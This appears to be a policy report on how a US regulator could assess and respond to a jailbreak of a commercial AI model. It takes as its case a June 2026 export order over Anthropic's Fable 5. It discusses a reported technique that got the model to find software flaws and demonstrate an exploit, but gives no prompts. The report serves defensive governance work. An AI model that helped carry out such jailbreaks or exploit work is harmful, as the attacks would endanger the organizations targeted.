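Few jailbreaks would trigger this duty. The directive, as quoted in emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015), defines a serious injury as one that risks death or causes permanent disfigurement or impairment. A planned attack on a hospital might qualify if the agency knew which hospital, but stolen research wouldn't. Even then, the agency would owe the warning to the hospital or its protectors, not to the developer who could fix the vulnerability. A later law, PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*, presses agencies to carry out the duty quickly, but Congress was worried about lethal plots, mainly by Iran.

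Anonymous delivery would suit jailbreaks rather well, though, because engineers can test an anonymous prompt by running it, whereas the missionary had to decide whether to believe the armed strangers at his door.

### How intelligence reaches the foreign investment committee

The closest working example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and regularly has to decide whether secret evidence justifies interfering with a private company. The law sets out most of the process. The directive on how intelligence agencies support CFIUS, ICD 211, is public only in redacted form, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

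U.S. Congress' *The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) requires the Director of National Intelligence to analyze the threat from each deal under review, include the views of all the relevant agencies, and identify known gaps in the intelligence. The act extended the deadline for the analysis from 20 days to 30, within a 45-day review. The director can write a shorter memo instead if they have analyzed the same buyer in the past year.

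The director sits on the committee but has no vote. Freshfields' *ODNI Releases 2025 Threat Assessment* (2025) explains that the intelligence agencies assess only the threat and take no view on the outcome. The committee assesses vulnerability and consequences, then combines them with the threat assessment. The middle columns of the table paraphrase CFIUS's official definitions and apply them to a jailbreak.

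| Part of the risk | Foreign purchase | Jailbreak | Who could assess a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Whether the buyer intends to do harm and is able to | Who has the technique, and what they want to do with it | An intelligence agency |
| Vulnerability | How exposed the American business is | How reliably and widely the technique works | CAISI or another laboratory |
| Consequences | What could follow if the buyer exploited that exposure | The harm to victims, beyond what attackers could do anyway | Agencies that protect the likely victims, using a laboratory's comparison with other models |

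This separation would have helped in June. Lutnick's letter was based on a threat, foreign military intelligence, while Amazon's finding concerned a vulnerability. If each part had had its own page, an official could have seen at once which one had almost no evidence.

The act also lets the director describe how a deal may affect the intelligence agencies' own work, for example if a foreign buyer acquires one of their suppliers, but only in an assessment separate from the threat analysis. This separation is worth copying because the NSA uses Mythos and so has its own interests. It should describe those interests in a different document from its judgment about a jailbreak.

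The committee can suspend a deal during the review, impose conditions or send the case to the president, who then has 15 days to act. Members who disagree must justify their alternative in writing. The president can block a deal only on credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the committee received 207 full notices in 2025 and imposed conditions in 25 cases, and presidents have blocked only 11 deals since 1990. One was Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, which President Biden prohibited and President Trump later allowed after reopening the review. The decision is just as political when analysts are kept out of it.

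The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. A difficult case can take 120 days. A buyer can usually wait that long without anyone getting hurt, but a jailbroken AI model already has users, and perhaps attackers. The division of labor doesn't depend on that timetable, though, and three short papers could be ready in a day. Another weakness is that the committee's threat analyses are secret, so outsiders can't tell how good they are.

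BIS sent the June letter without a comparable review. Kessler later told Congress that the order was a step toward government-wide standards for frontier models, according to Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026).

### The equities process and the Windows flaw of 2020

A US agency that discovers an unknown software flaw can tell the maker so it can be fixed, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The NSA provides the secretariat, and a board from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, weighs how widely the product is used, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and what intelligence the government would lose by disclosing it. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should tell the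 maker within seven business days where possible. Critics object that agencies that exploit flaws help decide whether to reveal them, and that agreements with foreign partners or contractors can keep a flaw out of the process.

A jailbreak probably would not qualify, because the charter excludes misusing a device's available features to make it behave in a non-standard way. But an agency would face much the same temptation to keep it secret. If the agency can see what a hostile group asks a model to do, it may prefer to leave the vulnerability unfixed and keep watching. A regulator should ask whether the agency has delayed a warning for this reason.

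In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in how Windows 10 checked certain digital certificates, the files used to verify who made a program or runs a website. An attacker could use the flaw to make malicious software look as if a trusted company had signed it. Microsoft released a patch on January 14 and credited the NSA, which had not previously accepted public credit for finding a flaw like this. The NSA called the flaw severe, while Microsoft rated it "Important", one step below its top grade, and said it had seen no attacks. Within about two days outside researchers had built working demonstrations.

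Others could verify the flaw without trusting the NSA, which disclosed the technique but not how it had found it. The disagreement over severity hardly mattered because installing a patch takes little effort. Withdrawing a model is much more disruptive, so a regulator has to take the difference between "severe" and "important" more seriously. The demonstrations also helped attackers target systems that hadn't been patched. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can avoid this by fixing the weakness before anyone publishes it.

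### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

On July 14 the White House launched Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse called for in the June executive order. The order required the Treasury to consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, and it made industry participation voluntary.

Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws from government and industry, ranks them and coordinates repairs, but it can't order a company to fix anything. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised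 too much, though they expected Gold Eagle to be of some help in deciding what to patch first. According to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), CISA was missing from the White House task force on AI that autumn.

Even if Gold Eagle accepted jailbreaks, an agency would first want to know how the data would be protected. Spies would obviously target a collection of unfixed flaws, and rival developers who took part might learn about each other's weaknesses.

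### Sources with commercial interests

The companies best placed to find jailbreaks often compete with the developer, invest in it or sell it services. An agency that ignored them would miss many warnings. Whatever a company's motives, the agency can check its technical claims, for example by testing whether a prompt produces working attack code.

A company can mislead an agency with a true report. Suppose it finds that a technique works on five models, including its own, but reports only a rival's model. The report may be accurate, and the regulator may still restrict the wrong thing. Rerunning the prompt on the rival's model would confirm the report without exposing the omission. The laboratory should therefore run the prompt on several companies' models, including the reporting company's, and the agency should ask that company what else it tested.

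People who check the claim can also have a stake in the result. The investment committee must have rules requiring members with conflicts of interest to step aside, and an outside monitor of a deal's conditions can't owe a fiduciary duty to the parties. A laboratory that depends on one developer for funding shouldn't be the only laboratory to test a model from that developer's rival.

### Whether analysts should recommend action

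The usual argument against recommendations from intelligence analysts is that analysts who have called for a ban will find it hard to report later that the danger was small. Officials may also suspect that the analysts chose evidence to support their recommendation. As with foreign investment, the agencies supply the information for terrorism alerts, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether to issue them.

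On the other hand, a regulator with three hours to act may not know what its options would achieve. The analysts may know, for instance, that closing the group's accounts would warn its members. The August 2001 brief to President Bush made no recommendations, and no one seems to have acted on it.

Analysts can forecast the effect of each response without choosing between them. They could write, "If the developer only closes the accounts we know about, the group will probably (70%) be back within two days. If it blocks this kind of request, the probability falls to about 20%" (these figures are also invented). Someone can score these forecasts later. The regulator still has to decide how much disruption to accept, because that isn't an intelligence question.

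### Whether the developer should see the evidence first

A developer can spot mistakes that nobody in government would notice, such as a test on an outdated version. It can search its records for other people using the technique, and it may be able to fix the flaw before the lawyers finish writing the order. But it has reasons to stall, or to block one prompt and announce that the problem is solved. An employee might leak the evidence, and if the agency suspects someone inside the company, showing the company anything could be reckless.

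Foreign investment law offers a compromise. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up four wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls had a right to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. Under a 2018 foreign investment act, judges in such cases read any secret evidence they need in private. It isn't clear that a court would apply the Ralls ruling to an export order, but separating the evidence this way also works for jailbreaks, because the developer needs the technique and the test conditions and can usually do without knowing the intelligence source.

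If a secret is essential, an engineer at the developer could get a one-time "read-in", which lets someone see a particular secret without a permanent clearance. ODNI's *ICD 406*, from January 2025, encourages agencies to use read-ins more.

In June, secrecy was a poor reason for telling Anthropic so little about the jailbreak. Anthropic had already read Amazon's report, so officials would have revealed almost nothing by confirming that they were relying on it. But they may have had good reason to withhold any intelligence they had about a China-linked group.

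### What a check of 24 to 72 hours could establish

Under ODNI's *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, which covers the most urgent messages to the president, agencies that are unsure whether a report is valid should send it. This rule makes sense for warnings, because an unnecessary message does little harm, but it would be a bad rule for restricting a model. The agency can send the warning within minutes, marked "untested", while a laboratory starts testing the evidence.

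An agency that refuses to let the developer see a technique can't have anyone test it unless the government has its own copy of the model, because a laboratory that runs a prompt on the developer's servers reveals the prompt to the developer. Anthropic keeps such data for 30 days.

The times below are rough estimates for a laboratory with staff on call and access to the model. They seem feasible because the UK institute once built a universal jailbreak in six hours.

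| By | Testers could establish | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Whether the technique works on the current version, and how often; whether a few rival models do the same tasks; whether the developer's records show anyone else using it | Whether it works beyond the finder's examples |
| 48 hours | How many of 30 randomly chosen harmful tasks it unblocks; whether a beginner can follow the instructions | Whether a variant would do more |
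| 72 hours | Whether a second team can extend it; whether it lasts through a long simulated attack; whether a first fix stops it | Whether a hostile group will use it, and how a well-defended victim would fare |

The extra two days matter most when the first day's test fails. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a laboratory reproduces true claims 80% of the time within 24 hours and 95% of the time within 72 hours. Suppose also that it wrongly confirms false claims 5% of the time. A success on the first day raises the chance that the claim is true to 94%, so there is little point in waiting. A failure on the first day still leaves a 17% chance, because the testers may have made a mistake or run out of time. If they still haven't reproduced the claim after 72 hours, the chance drops to 5%.

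A second laboratory adds much less if it copies the first one's script, because both could then make the same error, such as counting attack code that nobody ran. The second laboratory should get the instructions but not the first one's results. The UK institute would be a good choice, although the agency would have to clear the technique for release to an ally. The 2018 act allows the investment committee's chair to share information with allied governments for national security, and a regulator of AI models could use a similar power.

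Waiting is hardest to defend when someone is already using the technique. The fastest simulated attack on the UK institute's Zero Energy network took just over five hours, so an attacker could do a lot of damage in 72 hours. If the technique is already in use, the developer should block the affected requests first and let the laboratory test a preserved copy of the model. A day's delay is much easier to accept if the agency knows only that the technique exists.

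## Thresholds for a proportionate response

A laboratory can measure within about three days how well a jailbreak works, but a regulator still has to decide which results justify taking a model away from its users. Commerce had no published standard for that decision in June 2026. In the letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked Secretary Lutnick which evidentiary thresholds he had applied, whether he had judged every model by the same standard, what he would require before lifting the controls, and who would decide.

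An official came closest to setting a threshold by telling Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, so that it could make sure the government's own security agencies were ready. That threshold is based on a model's abilities and doesn't help anyone decide how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a response. Rozenshtein called the order "standardless". He also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had argued days earlier for a government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky.

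The assessment form, decision rule and response ladder below are proposals original to this report. No agency has adopted them, and the probabilities and dollar amounts are illustrative.

### A one-page assessment form

An analyst reporting a model vulnerability would fill in ten lines.

| Line | What the analyst writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Who can get what from which version of the model, and under what conditions |
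| Severity | The most likely harm and the worst realistic one, and who would suffer it |
| Generality | How many harmful tasks testers tried, how many the technique unblocked, and who chose them |
| Novelty | How named rival models and tools did on the same tasks, with the date |
| Likelihood | The chance that the flaw adds a serious harm before a fix, as a word and a number |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, with the reason |
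| Source interests | What the finder, the developer and the testers stand to gain |
| Dissent | Who disagrees, and why |
| What would change the judgment | A test result that would move the likelihood, and how far |
| Expiry | The date and hour after which nobody should rely on the form |

The analyst may write "not tested" under generality or novelty, but has to give a number for likelihood. A form with both marked "not tested" is still useful, because the regulator can see what to ask for. If someone has scored the jailbreak on Anthropic's draft severity scale, the four separate scores can go on the form too.

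The next table shows the form filled in twice for June. The first version uses David Sacks's public statement and what officials told Fox Business and Axios. The second uses what Anthropic published on June 12 and June 30. Neither side gave a probability or a dollar figure, so those entries are invented.

| Line | On the administration's account | On Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A workaround gives Fable 5 users the full hacking abilities of Mythos | Prompts get Fable 5 to find a few known flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one |
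| Severity | Break-ins at many organizations; a loss of about $10 billion | Mostly routine defensive work; at worst, help with one serious attack and a loss of about $1 billion |
| Generality | Every hacking task, though officials published no list | One behavior, inside the safety margin |
| Novelty | Large, because no other model reaches Mythos's level | None compared with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
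| Likelihood | Very unlikely (7.5%) | 0.3%, which is below the lowest official American term |
| Confidence | Low: a credible finder and calls from other companies, but no published tests | Moderate: Anthropic retested the reported outputs, but not what else the technique could do |
| Source interests | Amazon invests in Anthropic and also sells AI models; officials had an order to defend | Anthropic wanted its product back on sale |
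| Dissent | Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, thought the response was out of line with it | Sacks thought that a bypass opening up a cyberweapon had to be serious |
| What would change the judgment | The technique fails on most of 30 randomly chosen harmful tasks | The technique finds recent flaws that GPT-5.5 misses |
| Expiry | 72 hours after signing | 72 hours after signing |

The administration's version has an obvious gap on generality, and Anthropic's has one on novelty. A laboratory could have worked on both at once.

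The dissent line would have been especially useful in late June, when, according to Axios, the Pentagon and the NSA still hadn't approved Fable 5's return. The public never learned what the two agencies were worried about.

The form has no line for the developer's behavior, although an official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the flaw had led to the order. A stubborn developer makes a quick fix less likely, which gives attackers more time but doesn't make the flaw itself more harmful, so the analyst can account for that extra time in the likelihood.

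### When a measure is worth its cost

A regulator should act when the loss it can expect to prevent is greater than the cost of acting:

**p × e × L > C**

Here *p* is the probability that the flaw leads to a serious harm that would not have happened without it. *L* is the loss if that harm occurs, and *e* is the share of the loss that the measure would prevent. *C* is the cost of the measure to everyone, including people who can no longer use the model.

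Suppose the loss would be $10 billion, and withdrawing the model until the developer has a fix would prevent 80% of it at a cost of $200 million. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if *p* is above $200 million ÷ (0.8 × $10 billion), which is 2.5%.

Hardly anyone could estimate *p* directly, but it is the product of three probabilities that are easier to think about:

- the chance that the technique works as described
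- the chance that, if it works, someone uses it to cause the harm before a fix
- the chance that, if someone does, other tools would not have served them as well

The table shows how much the result depends on the third factor and on the size of the loss.

| | Other tools would nearly always have served | Other tools would have served half the time | The same, but the flaw is narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
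| Works as described | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Used before a fix | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Other tools would not have served | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *p* | 0.3% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Loss (*L*) | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Threshold for *p* | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Expected loss prevented | $24 million | $600 million | $60 million |
| Worth $200 million? | No | Yes | No |

The first two columns differ only in what attackers could do without the flaw, which was the main technical dispute in June. People who think other models would have served attackers nearly as well should oppose withdrawal, even if the technique works and the possible loss is huge. So should people who think the technique is narrow enough, even if they also think attackers had no good substitute.

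The 2.5% threshold also shows why the regulator needs a number. American analysts use "almost no chance" for anything from 1% to 5%, so an official who read only those words couldn't tell whether the estimate was above or below the threshold. The same analysts would call 7.5% "very unlikely", which hardly sounds like a reason to withdraw a product, even though it is three times the threshold in the second column.

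An analyst can set *e* below 1 because some attackers may already have what they wanted or may reach the model another way. Tom's Hardware notes that in April unauthorized outsiders got into the restricted Mythos model with information from a data breach. Withdrawing Fable 5 would not have stopped people like them. The analyst shouldn't also lower *e* to account for attackers' substitutes, since the third factor already covers those.

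The June order also covered Mythos 5, but the technique in Amazon's finding gave nobody access to that model, so *e* for that finding was close to zero. Officials would have needed a different reason to withdraw Mythos 5, such as the suspected Chinese access.

The cost of withdrawal is also open to dispute. Moussouris argued that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed any risk of attackers using the technique, according to Fortune (2026). If the lost defensive work raised the cost from $200 million to $800 million, the threshold would rise to 10%, and the figures in the second column would no longer justify withdrawal.

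### Comparing one measure with another

A measure can be worth its cost and still be a poor choice if a milder one would do nearly as well. Suppose that blocking the kind of request the technique relies on would cost the developer $20 million and prevent 60% of the loss. If *p* is 7.5% and the possible loss is $10 billion, the two measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
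|---|---|---|---|
| Block the affected requests | $450 million | $20 million | $430 million |
| Withdraw the model | $600 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Withdrawal costs another $180 million but prevents only another $150 million of expected loss. It becomes the better choice when *p* is above 9%, so the relevant threshold is higher than the 2.5% found by comparing withdrawal with doing nothing.

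This depends on how well the developer can separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Amazon's technique involved asking Fable 5 to repair code, and a crude block on such requests might have stopped much of the work customers were paying for. If the block cost more than $50 million, withdrawal would again be the better choice. A regulator should therefore ask the developer what it could block today and how many legitimate users the block would affect.

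### The response ladder

The ladder has five steps. The regulator can start at any step the findings support, and should choose the mildest one that adequately addresses the vulnerability.

| Step | What the regulator does | Minimum findings | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | Logs the report and asks the finder for the missing details | A specific claim about a named model | When someone refutes the claim or it moves up a step |
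| 2. Notify with a deadline | Gives the developer the technique, or a safe equivalent, and a date for its reply | An official or analyst has read the prompts and outputs | When a laboratory has checked the reply |
| 3. Require a fix | Sets a date for the repair while the model stays on sale | An independent laboratory has obtained clearly harmful output | When the technique and close variants fail |
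| 4. Restrict a function or user group | Has the developer block one kind of request or limit it to verified users | The same, plus a measured gain over the baseline, with *p* above the threshold for this measure | When the fix passes, or after 30 days without renewal |
| 5. Suspend briefly | Has the developer withdraw the model | The same, plus a reason why step 4 would fail, with *p* above the threshold for going beyond step 4 | Automatically after 72 hours |

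Developers already have some of the tools for step 4. When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic also says in its list of Fable 5's safeguards that it expects to block high-risk security work until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

The regulator would need legal authority for the last three steps, and the export rule that Commerce used in June is poorly suited to them. Steps 1 and 2 require little more than a contact at each company whom the regulator can reach by phone.

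The threshold for a 72-hour suspension isn't lower merely because the suspension is short. If it lasts a tenth as long as a full withdrawal, it may cause about a tenth of the disruption, but it also prevents only about a tenth of the harm. The time limit reduces the damage if the assessment is wrong. A suspension that started when Anthropic received Lutnick's letter would have ended at 5:21 p.m. on Monday, June 15. To renew it, Lutnick would have had to sign a new form that included the results of the weekend's tests.

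In June, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. But he didn't say whether a patch meant blocking one prompt, blocking its variants or making every jailbreak impossible, which are very different demands.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding supports step 2, and possibly step 3 because of the exploit demonstration. On the administration's account, with *p* at 7.5%, the finding supports step 4, or step 5 if the block would have been too expensive.

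The case for suspension would be much stronger if officials had good evidence that a China-linked group was already using the technique. The second factor might then rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and *p* to 22.5%, far above the 9% needed to go beyond step 4. Press reports about the group don't establish that it was using the technique, but officials may have known more than they disclosed.

### An emergency route

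Some cases can't wait for a laboratory. An official could go straight to step 5 if all three of these conditions hold:

- The agency has direct evidence that someone hostile is using the technique, or a specific reason to expect it within hours.
- The likely harm includes deaths or the failure of an essential service.
- The developer can't block the affected requests in time.

The official would sign a form within two hours, with the untested lines marked, and would give the developer enough detail to reproduce the problem. A laboratory would start work the same day. The suspension would lapse after 72 hours, and the official could not renew it on the same evidence.

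Anthropic has made a similar promise. It is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and says it will start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. A regulator that waited for such attacks would usually act too late, so the emergency route also covers attacks that the agency has a specific reason to expect.

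### The US cyber agency's decision tree

Governments already use fixed criteria to decide how quickly to deal with ordinary software flaws. CISA's guide (2022) describes its version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that uses a few questions to select one of four responses.

| Response | Who gets involved | When to fix the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Nobody beyond the usual staff | With the normal updates |
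| Track* | The same, but they may need to watch it more closely | With the normal updates |
| Attend | Supervisors | Sooner than normal |
| Act | Supervisors and leaders | As soon as possible |

The first question is whether attackers are using the flaw, and the possible answers are no evidence of use, a public demonstration, or active use. The second is whether an attacker can reliably automate the first four stages of an attack, from finding targets to exploiting them. The third is whether the attacker gets partial or total control of the affected software. The last combines the flaw's importance to essential services with its effect on public well-being, and the answer is low, medium or high. It is automatically high if people are likely to die or a financial system could collapse.

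Only four of the 36 possible combinations of these answers lead to "Act", and all four require that attackers are actively using the flaw. Before June 12 nobody had published a demonstration of Amazon's technique or evidence of its use, so the most urgent response the tree could have produced was "Attend".

Secret intelligence might not meet CISA's definition of active use, which is based on shared, observable and reliable evidence, with public reporting from a credible source. An intercepted message is neither shared nor public. The definition makes sense for a guide that thousands of organizations use, but an intelligence agency's main contribution is often evidence that nobody else has.

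CISA's guide is also about patches, which are usually easy to install, so it gives a flaw the same priority whether the fix takes five minutes or shuts down a factory. A regulator considering a popular AI model can't ignore the burden of the remedy, because it is one of the two things the decision rule compares.

Still, two details of CISA's approach are worth copying. CISA tells analysts to record when they answered the question about active use, because the answer changes. It also counts an attack that works only occasionally as partial control if the attacker can't realistically make enough attempts to get total control. Analysts should apply the same test to a jailbreak that works in 3 of 40 tries.

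CISA's analysts can't answer "unknown". They choose the most reasonable assumption based on earlier events, which requires reliable historical evidence, according to the guide. CISA has years of records on software flaws, but nobody has a comparable record of jailbreaks. The proposed form therefore lets analysts write "not tested" where they have no test results, but still requires them to give an overall probability.

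### Patch deadlines

Two days before the order against Anthropic, CISA (2026) announced a directive that sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to repair software flaws. It was worried that attackers would use AI to exploit flaws soon after a patch comes out. The deadlines depend on four questions in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026):

1. Can outsiders reach the affected system?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used?
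3. Can an attacker automate every step?
4. Does the attacker get partial or total control?

The agency must fix a flaw within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in if outsiders can reach the system, the flaw is on the list, and an attacker can automate the attack and take total control. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the three-day deadline also applies to a listed flaw on a reachable system if an attacker can do only one of those two things. Less dangerous flaws get 14 or 60 days, and some can wait for the system's next major upgrade.

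CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every cataloged flaw, so each agency only has to work out whether outsiders can reach its systems. The same arrangement would suit jailbreaks. CAISI could fill in the technical lines of the form once, and the regulator and its allies could use them without repeating the work.

Most flaws are not urgent. At one large agency that CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If half of a regulator's jailbreak reports reached step 4 of the response ladder, the regulator's minimum findings would probably be too weak.

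Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, notes that the deadlines can move as facts change. An agency that disconnects a system from the internet may get longer to repair it. Similarly, a developer that blocks the affected requests today could have more time to build a precise classifier. CISA's guidance for the most urgent flaws also sets a timetable much like the emergency route's. Staff establish the scope of the problem within two hours, preserve evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, and report findings and recommendations within 48 to 72 hours.

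The directive is a weaker model for step 3, because its deadlines assume a patch exists. The law firm Wiley Rein makes this point in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Developers often have no patch when they first hear of a jailbreak. Fable 5 came back with its new classifier almost three weeks after the order. A three-day deadline would have been reasonable for a temporary block, but not for that classifier.

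Deadlines also don't guarantee repairs. CISA officials cited a Verizon report that found organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to do so. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Nobody yet knows how well the new deadlines will work. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting them, and FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules.

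### The objection from catastrophic losses

Some people will object that a rule based on expected loss looks reassuring in the cases where a mistake would be worst. For example, the narrow flaw in the earlier table has a threshold of 25%, but it might turn out to open the way to something much larger.

The rule can account for this if the analyst uses the average loss instead of the most likely one. Suppose the narrow flaw would cause $1 billion of damage 98% of the time and $200 billion the other 2%. The average is about $5 billion, and the threshold falls from 25% to 5%, so withdrawal is worthwhile at a *p* of 7.5%. The analyst should therefore put the worst realistic case on the form with its own probability, even when that probability is small.

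Comparing expected damage with the cost of a response can go too far when the claimed damage is extreme. If someone claims that a jailbreak could cause $100 trillion of damage, a probability of one in 400,000 is enough to justify spending $200 million. No analyst can tell one in 400,000 from one in 40 million, so the decision would depend entirely on who described the most frightening outcome.

When an agency warns of an unlikely disaster, the regulator should ask how the technique would lead to it and which steps someone has tested. If the model has completed the hardest step in a laboratory, the probability of disaster has risen from tiny to appreciable. If nobody can describe the steps, the warning justifies urgent testing but is a poor reason to withdraw the model.

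The rule also treats a certain loss of $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as equally bad. Most people would pay extra to avoid the second, which is why they buy insurance. A government could decide to give double weight to losses that involve many deaths or can't be reversed, which would halve the thresholds. That is a political choice, and it would be better to make it before a crisis.

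### The objection that people will game the numbers

Anyone who supplies the numbers can influence the answer without any single entry looking dishonest, because small biases multiply. An analyst who wants a restriction and raises each of the three factors by half will more than triple *p*. A developer that lowers each factor by a third will turn 7.5% into 2.2%, just below the 2.5% threshold.

The best protection is to have different organizations supply different numbers. Under the division of labor borrowed from foreign investment reviews, a laboratory would estimate the first and third factors and the intelligence agency would estimate the second. The regulator can set standard ranges for losses and costs before it knows which company's model is vulnerable. The developer should be able to challenge all of these figures but not supply them.

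Officials may also be tempted to count benefits unrelated to the flaw. One person familiar with the June order told Axios that it would ultimately stop companies from defying the White House. That benefit shouldn't count toward *L*. The emergency route is also open to abuse, since any official who wants to act quickly can call a case an emergency. A regulator should have to report each use of this route to Congress, along with what the laboratory later found.

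### The objection that the numbers are invented

A regulator that withdraws a model is acting as if the danger justified the cost, whether or not it writes down an estimate. With the figures used here, that means acting as if *p* were above 2.5%. Nobody can measure the chance that a criminal group will use a jailbreak before it is fixed, and multiplying three guesses only gives another guess, but writing down the factors lets others see which guess the decision depends on.

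The analyst should try a range for each factor. Suppose the chance that the technique works is between 30% and 70%, the chance that it is used before a fix is between 10% and 50%, and the chance that other tools would not have done the job is between 2% and 50%. Multiplying these gives a range of 0.06% to 17.5%, which looks too wide to be useful.

But the ranges also show that the regulator should test the third factor first, and running the same tasks on a few rival models could take only an afternoon. If the third factor is 0.02, *p* is at most 0.7% even with the highest values for the other two, so withdrawal isn't worth $200 million. If it is 0.5, *p* is between 1.5% and 17.5%, and the regulator needs to know more about the other factors.

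A decision tree shows no numbers, which may make it easier to use at two in the morning. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* requires every question and outcome to be explainable to a non-expert, which is a good rule for the ladder too. But a tree's designers still make judgments about probability and harm, for example when they decide that a flaw nobody has used yet can never reach "Act". It is sensible to use the arithmetic in advance to set the minimum findings for each step, then have the official on duty check for those findings.

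### The objection from delay

Analysts should be able to fill in the form in less than an hour, because "not tested" is a permitted answer. This partly answers the last objection, that attackers could act before the assessment is finished. The tests take longer, and whether to suspend a model while they run depends on how much harm a day's delay could allow.

Suppose the analyst thinks the 0.3% and 7.5% cases are equally likely, and a laboratory can find out which is right in one day. Suppose also that the danger is spread evenly over the 20 days the developer needs for a fix. If the regulator waits for the result and the flaw proves dangerous, it has lost a day's protection, worth a twentieth of $600 million, or $30 million. If it suspends the model immediately and the flaw proves harmless, it has wasted the cost of a day's suspension. With even odds, it should suspend the model before the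 result arrives only if a day's suspension costs less than about $30 million.

Withdrawing the model would cost $200 million over 20 days. If that cost were spread evenly, it would be $10 million a day, which favors suspending the model at once. But the first day would probably cost far more than the average, because most of the disruption comes when the model first goes offline. If half the total cost fell on that day, the regulator should test before suspending. Meanwhile, it could ask the developer to block the affected requests, which in the earlier example would cost $20 million for the entire period.
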